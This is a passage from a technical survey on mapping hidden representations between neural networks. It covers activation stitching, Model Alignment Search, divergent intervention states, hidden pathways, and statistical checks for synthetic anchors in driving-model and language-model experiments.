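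Training on outputs has an advantage over direct matching, because a mapped state can be close to B's own and still not work in B. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from a language model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. After scaling to equal length, the mapped states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own. The larger model's output normally contained the right answer for 8.8% of 396 multi-step reasoning questions. Replacing its states with the mapped ones reduced this to 0.3%, and correcting their length raised it only to 0.8%. Reinserting the model's own states changed nothing, so the replacement procedure did not cause the drop.

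### Differences from stitching

Stitching replaces all of B's state, so the map needs to produce only one adequate state for each output. The map can also draw on parts of A's state that A never uses. Model Alignment Search replaces only part of B's state, and the transferred part has to work with the rest.

Grant compared Model Alignment Search with stitching on GRUs, networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a state at each step. Each sequence contained 1 to 20 object tokens and then a signal, after which the network had to produce the same number of response tokens. The networks did this with over 99.99% accuracy. Model Alignment Search could compress the transferred information to about 4 of the state's 128 dimensions, while stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2. Grant takes this as evidence that stitching is less restrictive. The comparison is slightly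 uneven, because stitching's score covers only the direction in which Grant trained it.

Model Alignment Search also needs only one matrix per model, whereas one-way stitching needs n(n − 1) matrices to compare n models. For ten models, that is 10 matrices instead of 90. However, Grant's experiments compare only two models at a time, and training many together might make the alignments worse.

Two-way swaps don't solve the earlier problem of model C, which brakes for the ambulance that always accompanies a person on the road. Transferring C's ambulance coordinate into B's person coordinate gives the right decision, and so does the reverse. The within-model swaps work too, so the method would score the alignment as perfect even though the features differ.

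### Results with Model Alignment Search

Grant next compared a GRU with a small transformer trained on the same counting task. Two standard measures, which correlate one model's similarities between inputs with the other's, suggested that their hidden states had a good deal in common, but swaps transferred poorly. Earlier work had found that such transformers recount the tokens at every step instead of storing the count in one state. The low swap score therefore accurately measures what a single state can transfer, but it doesn't show that the transformer fails to represent number.

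The method can also target one variable. Grant trained other GRUs to respond with the number of objects modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS could find a count in each network, but the counts transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. In an arithmetic task, the number of remaining operations aligned better with the first network's count than the running total did. Restricting the total to the same range of values improved its alignment, but it still aligned less well than the number of remaining operations.

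In the largest test, Grant fine-tuned copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on either toxic or nontoxic text. Toxic models aligned better with one another than with nontoxic ones, while nontoxic models aligned about equally well with both kinds. Grant suggests diagnosing a new model by comparing it with known ones, but on these results only a toxic reference model would help.

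### Swaps that leave the data manifold

Grant, Han and two colleagues later studied whether built states resemble natural ones. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), they call a state divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution for the class it is meant to represent.

They begin with a simple proof that combining coordinates from two natural states can produce a state outside the natural set. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Both c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first state and the second coordinate from the second state gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc. Many other pairs combine into states inside the disc, but enough swaps will produce some outside it.

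The only convex shapes in which swaps always produce another state inside the shape are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Such a shape must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take, because swaps can build any combination by starting with a state that has the first value and swapping in each remaining value from a state that has it. A convex shape that contains all these combinations is a box.

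Natural states would fill a box only if every value of one feature could occur with every value of the others. If traffic always brakes for a person on the road, natural states don't fill the box, because a person on the road never occurs with traffic that isn't braking. Replacing x2 but not x3, the coordinate for braking traffic, gives (1, 1, 0), the same state as the earlier minimal edit.

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods:

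- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two conditions' average states. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a combination of a few features, then rebuilds it. They tested one on a single layer of the same model.
- Boundless DAS, the method from *Interpretability at Scale*, swaps parts of states in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another, using the pairing that minimizes this average. For all three methods, the built states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. The researchers stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

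### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergent state is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. If the next layer multiplies the state h by W, and Wv = 0, then adding v has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Nonlinear layers can also remove differences. Suppose two coordinates are always either both 5 or both 1, and later layers use only the sign of the second. A swap can produce (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output is the same as for (5, 5).

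Divergence can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states. Grant and colleagues show this with a small circuit that returns yes if the outputs of three units sum to more than zero. The circuit's input has coordinates h₁ to h₄, and the third unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, or 0 if this is negative. The natural yes states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural no states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs 0 for all four.

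The average yes state minus the average no state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first no state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0. The answer changes to yes, as intended, but only because of a unit that no natural state activates.

The researchers confirm the cause by moving the built state to the nearest mixture of natural yes states, which turns the answer back to no. This check is weaker than it looks because the circuit answers no to that mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), even though it is the average of the two yes states. Adding the same difference to the second no state also changes the answer to yes, but through the first unit, which a natural yes state also uses. Moving that built state to the nearest mixture turns the answer back to no as well.

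A built state can also change behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third possible answer and a signal from the surrounding context. With the built state, the circuit outputs yes when the signal is below 0.75 and the third answer when it is above 0.75. With natural states, it never outputs the third answer when the signal is below 1. Someone who tested the built state only with signals below 0.75 would conclude that it behaves normally.

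Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a change can control the output, it doesn't matter which units produce the effect. But a map between two models is meant to describe how they process real inputs, so a hidden pathway in either model would undermine it.

### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by pulling built states towards natural ones. For each swap, they look for natural inputs that already have the combination of values the swap is supposed to create. They average the states for these inputs to get a counterfactual latent vector, h_CL, and add the following loss to the usual DAS training:

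L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The first term penalises distance from the natural average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A weight ε controls how much the loss counts relative to getting the right output.

Grant had introduced this loss in *Model Alignment Search* for cases where researchers can record one system's states but can't intervene on them, as with most brain recordings. He simulated this with two networks by excluding one network's outputs from the training. The loss gave better transfer into that network than either form of stitching he tried.

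On the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers also tested a version that applies the loss separately to each variable's part of the state. Their synthetic data had ten classes defined by two features, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS training gave a distance of 0.032 along the two features and an accuracy of 0.997, while training with only the new loss gave 0.007 and 0.999.

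The new loss also helped when they fitted Q on one group of classes and tested it on another group with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other group. The runs used three combinations of losses, so some other effect of the losses could account for part of this relationship.

The loss is awkward to use for rare situations because it needs natural examples of the combination that the swap is meant to create, and those examples could serve as anchors themselves. Even in the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, the dataset contained so few suitable examples that the researchers generated new text to supply them. The version that treats each variable separately could in principle use examples that match in only one variable.

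Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways are gone, because a small change can still activate one. Their loss doesn't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence, and they had no general method for doing so.

### Evidence from states that no input produces

Researchers disagree about how much such states can show. The case against them goes back to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They describe a swap along the direction

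v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2.

The disconnected direction differs between the source and the target, but no later layer uses it. The dormant direction can change the output, but has the same value in both. If the source and target differ by 2 along the disconnected direction, swapping along v changes the target by 1 along both the disconnected and dormant directions. The change along the dormant direction then affects the output, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model uses the disconnected direction.

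Sutter and colleagues argue that this can happen even when the built state looks natural. Suppose model A brakes whenever x2 exceeds 0.5, and someone takes two empty roads, the source (3, 0) and the target (1, 0), and replaces the target's component along the diagonal between x1 and x2 with the source's. The states differ by (2, 0), whose part along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the built state is (2, 1). The model brakes, which suggests that it responds to x1. But (2, 1) is an ordinary state for a road with a person on it, so a check for unnatural states would not flag it.

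They found a likely real case in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping values in a two-dimensional part of its state controlled whether it carried a one in addition. Yet when they removed both dimensions, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions, but not proof, because it may have compensated for the loss.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that a genuine representation can include directions that later layers ignore. For instance, a model might represent a person as (1, 1) while the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The correct swap changes both coordinates, so changing an unused one doesn't prove that the result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe a swap that did identify a real feature, which they confirmed with further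 experiments on how the model computes its answer.

Built states can also isolate effects that recorded data can't. If x2 and x3 always change together in recorded frames, natural states can't show which of them makes model A brake. Replacing only x2 can show this, even though no recording contains the resulting state.

So a state that no input produces can be evidence for a correspondence, but only if a check shows that the later layers reach the right output in the usual way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well such checks work by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could turn them off to see which swaps depended on them.

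Distance from natural states was a poor way to identify successes that depended on planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, and these successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen didn't test the counterfactual latent loss, but this result suggests that pulling built states towards natural ones may not remove the wrong mechanism.

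DAS also tended to find the planted pathways. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in the later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Their own check limits each later neuron to the range of values it takes on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 on pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal range. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on pathways that used unusual combinations of normal values.

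In unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. It flagged about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. That model had no planted pathway to turn off, so they couldn't confirm that the flagged successes used the wrong mechanism. The low rate elsewhere is encouraging, but at the same threshold the check detected less than 3% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range.

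## Choosing and checking a set of synthetic anchors

It is worth setting aside some real rare cases for a final test before making any synthetic anchors. Synthetic cases can't replace them, even for deciding how large an error to tolerate. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this problem for networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation, a task where only synthetic images have reliable labels. The networks make larger errors on real images, so an error threshold set on synthetic images is likely to be too small. A map between two driving models could likewise stay within its tolerance on every rendering but exceed it on camera frames.

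### Confirming the intended change

Each anchor should show the intended change and few others. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) checks this automatically for edited photographs, including driving scenes. A language model identifies from the edit instruction which object should change. A detector and a segmentation model outline that object, using the edited image if the edit adds something and the original otherwise. The program then aligns the two images and counts the pixels that differ noticeably in colour or structure. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. A second attempt recovers about 20% of the failed edits, and Ding and colleagues drop the rest.

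This check catches edits that left the road empty or repainted the whole street. It can miss faint changes, such as those an autoencoder makes throughout an image, so null edits are still necessary. Dropping failed edits may bias the anchors if the editor fails more often on difficult scenes, such as a person half hidden at night.

A figure that the detector recognises may still have no effect on model A, so the driving example also needs a check that x2 differs between the edited frame and its null edit. If it doesn't, the anchor can't help determine the weight on x2. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* trains a separate predictor to confirm the change. This is harder for a rare feature, because the recorded data contain few examples of it.

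### Scoring each anchor in each model

The next check is whether the anchor's activations look normal in each model, scored separately. One can measure the distance from the anchor's activations to the nearest natural ones, then find the percentage of held-out natural inputs that are at least as far from their own nearest neighbors. These percentages are comparable between the two models, even though a distance of 4 may be ordinary in one and extreme in the other.

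A poorly chosen similarity measure can make every anchor look natural. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) averaged language models' activations over the tokens of a text. Almost any two words then had a cosine similarity near 1, because the activation at the first token dominated the average. Leaving out the first token solved the problem.

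A model may process an image abnormally even when its activations are normal and its output is correct. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested this with ten image generators and three driving models, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The output depends most on the parts of the image that had to change most. The researchers compared these parts between recorded frames and synthetic versions of the same frames.

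For all three models, how closely a synthetic image matched the recording, in appearance or in the model's output, correlated only weakly and inconsistently with whether the model relied on the same parts of both. The search is noisy, and its scores can't be compared between models, so Safaei and colleagues compare generators only within one model. The method also needs a recording of each scene, so in practice it can test a generator on common scenes but not on those missing from the recordings.

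Matched recordings also make it possible to find traces that a check on activations alone would miss. For example, model B's value of 6 for the rendered empty road (1, 0) looks natural because B also gives 6 for the recorded road (3, 0).

### The convex-hull filter

A strict filter on closeness to natural data would reject the rare scenes. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes a similar tension in generators. Closely following past data may keep a generator from producing new edge cases, but one designed for diversity may produce physically impossible data.

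In *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (February 2026), Browder, Duh and colleagues studied machine translations from English to Zulu as synthetic training data. They represented each sentence by 1,024 numbers and reduced these to two with principal component analysis. They then picked four English sentences at random and drew the convex hull of their four points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. They drew a second hull around the human translations of the same sentences. Of the new English sentences that fall inside the first hull, they suggest using only those whose machine translations are likely to fall inside the second.

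Browder and colleagues chose the four sentences at random 500 times and each time looked at the ten new sentences nearest the centre of the English hull. On average, 5.47 of the ten translations fell inside the Zulu hull. In the example they print, the filter would have removed one of the six religious sentences and two of the four on other themes, because their translations fell outside the Zulu hull. The translations of the other two non-religious sentences fell near its edge. This single example is weak evidence, and they did not train a translation model on the filtered data to see whether the filter helps.

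For maps, the filter has the same limit as learned anchors that are weighted averages of recorded ones. Every point in the hull is such an average, so it can't add a direction that the natural anchors lack. The hull of the three empty roads runs from (1, 0) to (3, 0). The filter keeps (1.5, 0), which adds no new direction, and rejects (1, 1), even if it is a real camera frame.

Reducing the number of dimensions first, as Browder and colleagues do, has the opposite fault. Since x2 never varies among the empty roads, their only principal component is x1. After the reduction, (2, 1) and (2, 50) both become 2 and pass. The filter no longer rejects rare scenes, but it also can't detect a wrong value of x2.

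Without the reduction, the filter would reject most ordinary inputs too. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing samples, unless the number of existing samples grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer of a language model can have thousands of dimensions.

Filters based on plausibility may have a milder form of the same fault. In *A Filtered Mixture-of-Generators for Fully Synthetic Survival Training*, Rizzi, Lomurno and colleagues (2026) used four generators to make synthetic patient records, then trained models on them to predict survival times. Other models, trained on real records, scored the plausibility of each synthetic one. For each of 16 datasets, the researchers searched for the selection rule that worked best on real validation data, including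 what share of the records to choose at random instead of by score. The best rules chose an average of 36% at random, and only one relied on scores alone. On six datasets the random share reached the search's upper limit of 50%, so an even larger share might have worked better.

Rizzi and colleagues suggest that typical patients get the best scores, so choosing only top scorers leaves out rare cases. They didn't test this explanation directly. The scores were still useful, because the tuned rules gave better predictions on average than training on real data, while choosing every record at random gave worse ones. The largest loss was on a dataset where only 8% of patients had the event of interest, probably because the generators had too few examples to learn from.

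Synthetic data can also help without looking natural. In *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), synthetic images for pose estimation were partly separate from real ones in a plot of their features. Training on the synthetic images alone worked poorly, but adding them to real images seemed to help.

A better filter for anchors would ignore the rare feature's direction and check all the others. For (1, 1), this means checking that x1 = 1 is normal for the road in question. The filter needs a rough estimate of the rare feature's direction, which a few real cases may provide. It will miss a trace that lies along that direction, so the later checks have to catch it.

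### Limiting the influence of synthetic anchors

One can give synthetic anchors less weight than recorded ones during fitting. If anchor i has weight ωᵢ, the fit minimises Σ ωᵢ‖xᵢM − yᵢ‖². Limiting each anchor's leverage isn't enough, because many renderings that share a trace can still have high combined leverage.

Suppose k recorded frames and n renderings all show a person at (1, 1), and each rendering has weight ω. The renderings' combined leverage is

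H = ωn/(ωn + k),

and the error in the weight on x2 is H times the size of the trace. The earlier case of one recorded frame and 99 renderings with a trace of 4 gave an error of 3.96. If the renderings together count for a quarter of a recorded frame, H is 0.2 and the error falls to 0.8. The disadvantage is that the weight on x2 then depends mostly on one recorded frame, including its noise.

If there are no recorded frames of a person, k is 0 and H is 1 however small ω is, so reducing the weights doesn't help. Sharing the leverage equally between two generators may help if their traces differ. With traces of 4 and −1, the error would be 1.5.

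Another useful check is to remove all the anchors that one generator produced and refit the map. If the map changes a lot, it depends on that generator, but this doesn't show that the generator is wrong.

### Testing the fitted map

Suppose the contaminated map, with a weight of 7 on x2 instead of 3, has passed all the earlier checks. The table compares its errors with those of the correct map. The first renderer adds 4 to B's coordinate, the second subtracts 1, and the third has the same sharp shadows as the first.

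| Test scene | B's value | Error of contaminated map | Error of correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded empty road, (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First renderer, person, (1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| First renderer, empty road, (1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Second renderer, person, (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Third renderer, person, (1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Recorded person, (1, 1) | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The second renderer reveals the wrong map's error, but the correct map also has an error there, so a disagreement between renderers shows only that at least one of them leaves a trace. With the third renderer, as with the first, the wrong map appears to have no error on scenes with a person.

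A second generator is therefore useful only if it leaves different traces from the first, and research on detecting AI-generated images suggests that generators often do. *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026) reports that images from different generators form separate clusters in CLIP's features. In *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the same photographs went through either an autoencoder or a different kind of upsampling network, and detectors trained on the two sets learned different features. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) finds that detectors can be almost perfect on images from known generators but miss many from a newer one, though the newer images also came from different prompts.

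But many generators leave some of the same traces. Nebioglu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a classifier trained on one generator's images also recognised images from generators with other designs. Two image editors from different companies may use similar autoencoders, so a driving simulator would probably be a better second source than another editor.

Another test shuffles the labels that record which anchors show the rare feature. Chaibub Neto (2018) explains why the kind of shuffle matters in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*. In a medical study where most patients are men and most healthy volunteers are women, for example, a program might detect sex instead of disease. Shuffling the disease labels within each sex breaks their direct link with the measurements but keeps the link through sex. If the program still predicts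 the shuffled labels better than chance, it is using sex.

For anchors, the generator takes the place of sex. Suppose there are ten recorded empty roads, five rendered empty roads and five rendered roads with a person. After subtracting the part that x1 explains, B's values are 0, 4 and 7 respectively, so B's value is on average 5.7 higher for the anchors with a person than for the rest. Shuffling the person labels only among the ten renderings leaves an average difference of 3.7, which comes from the renderer. Shuffling them across all 20 anchors hides this effect, because the average difference falls to zero and the whole 5.7 seems to come from the person. B does respond to the person as well, since the true labels give the largest difference of all 252 ways to assign the labels among the renderings.

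If every rendering showed a person, shuffling within the renderings would change nothing, so the test couldn't separate the two effects. The test also can't detect a trace if nobody recorded its source.

A different shuffle breaks the pairing between the two models' representations to estimate how much similarity could arise by chance. After correcting for chance, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the models' width and depth largely explain earlier reports of global similarity, though similarity among close neighbours remains. Researchers who pick the best of many pairs of layers should pick the best pair again after every shuffle, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does. The contaminated map would pass this test because its fit is much better than chance.

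### How many real cases are enough

The recorded person is the only test in the table that gives the correct map an error of zero and the contaminated map an error of 4. Let Δ be the average error one wants to detect, and σ the standard deviation of the map's errors from scene to scene. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the error, the number of independent cases is roughly

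n = (1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² = 7.84σ²/Δ².

A handful of real cases is enough to detect a large artefact but not a small one. If σ is 2, detecting an average error of 1 takes 7.84 × 4 = 31.4 cases, rounded up to 32, or about 34 if σ has to be estimated from the same cases. An error of 0.5 needs about four times as many, while the contaminated map's error of 4 needs only about five cases.

Consecutive frames of the same person aren't independent cases. Suppose each incident provides ten frames whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The test then needs 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 times as many frames, or 279 instead of 34, which come from 28 incidents. If one frame in 10,000 shows a person on the road, finding 279 such frames takes about 2.8 million frames.

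An average can also hide a failure that affects only rare scenes. If the map fails in 10% of scenes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent scenes is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29.

### Checking each category separately

Synthetic anchors may improve a map for one kind of input and damage it for another. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) shows how an average score can hide a similar trade-off in text embedders, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search and classification. Adding several kinds of synthetic training text raised the average score on a benchmark of 56 datasets for every embedder the researchers trained, including one that rose from 65.4 to 66.9.

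They then took four kinds of text, defined by whether the query and the matching document were short or long, and trained a model on each of the 16 combinations together with the ordinary data. They estimated each kind's effect by subtracting the average score of the eight models trained without it from that of the eight trained with it. Long queries with short documents raised classification scores by 6.65 points. Short queries with long documents raised scores for reranking, which puts search results in order, by 0.27 points but lowered those for sentence similarity by 1.34. Short queries with short documents did not significantly improve any category, and most individual tasks showed no significant change from any of the four kinds.

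The same design works for synthetic anchors, and it takes much less compute because each combination requires only a new least-squares fit. For the driving models, the categories could include empty roads, people on the road, and braking traffic with no person present. Testing many categories will produce some apparently significant changes by chance, so it helps to decide in advance which categories matter most.

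### Why a close fit is not enough

In Zhang and Xin's Pythia experiment, published in June 2026, replacing the larger model's states with mapped ones ruined its answers, despite a cosine similarity of about 0.97 and an R² of 0.88. When they instead added a small amount of the mapped state, the share of correct answers rose by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 1.26), which is no clear benefit.

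The receiving model already had the whole question and its context, so the smaller model's states could add little new information. The receiver also answered fewer than 10% of the questions without help. The lack of improvement is therefore weaker evidence against the map than the damage from replacement. Mapped states from the wrong questions did about as much harm as those from the right ones, with accuracy after scaling of 0.5% and 0.8%, respectively. The small remaining error was evidently enough to make the states unusable for this purpose.

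Cosine similarity can also be high because all of a model's states share a large component. Suppose every state has one coordinate fixed at 10 and another that is either 1 or −1. A map that always predicts (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with every state, even though its prediction doesn't depend on the input. Zhang and Xin's R² suggests that their map did better than this, but a cosine score should always come with the score for mismatched inputs.

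Cárdenas Piepereit's August 2026 study tested small neural networks as maps between language models from different families. For three pairs of models, the mapped state for a question was closest to the target model's own state for that question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The study then inserted the mapped state into the target model, gave it only the prompt "Answer:", and had it write a short text. The test was whether that text's representation was closest to that of the original question.

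From Qwen2 to Phi-3, this worked in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. It didn't work for either pair with Mistral-7B as the target, although the maps for those pairs fitted just as well. Even the successful texts were usually only related to the question. For example, after receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

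The positive result is fragile. The 30 trials gave a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 40%, and they were not fully independent because they were ten questions repeated three times. The failures with Mistral are also hard to interpret. Inserting Mistral's own state for each question would show whether the procedure can work in that model at all.

### Recovery tests

These checks might all miss an artefact, and nobody knows the right answer for real models. A recovery test runs the same procedure on simulated data for which the researcher has chosen the answer.

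Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested a common way of comparing vision models with people. Researchers often fit a linear transformation to each model's representations to predict people's choices, then conclude that the model with the best predictions represents images most like people do. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 models to 4.5 million choices from an existing experiment, in which people saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. They then used one fitted model to simulate new choices, with as much randomness as people show, and refitted all 20 models to the simulated data. The model that had produced the choices should have predicted them best.

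The model that had produced the simulated choices came out best less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic, and one version of CLIP often came out best when another model had produced the data. Giving every model the same number of coordinates didn't help. Less flexible transformations made it easier to identify the right model but predicted people's choices less well. So the map with the lowest error isn't necessarily the best evidence of a correspondence, and a rotation may be more informative than an unrestricted map even if it fits less closely.

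A recovery test for synthetic anchors could work as follows:

1. Take model A's actual representations of the anchors and choose a map M.
2. Simulate model B's representations as XM plus realistic noise.
3. Add a trace of known size to the synthetic anchors' values.
4. Run the whole procedure and record whether any check detects the trace.
5. Repeat this many times, with and without the trace, to measure how often the checks miss it and how often they give a false alarm.

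Safaei and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They built a case in which they knew what the model relied on, and their method detected it even though the model's outputs did not show it.

A simulation can only include problems that someone thought of. If its traces always add a constant to B's coordinate, good results are no evidence about traces that interact with the rare feature. Simulating B as a linear function of A also assumes that a correct linear map exists, which may not be true of the real models.
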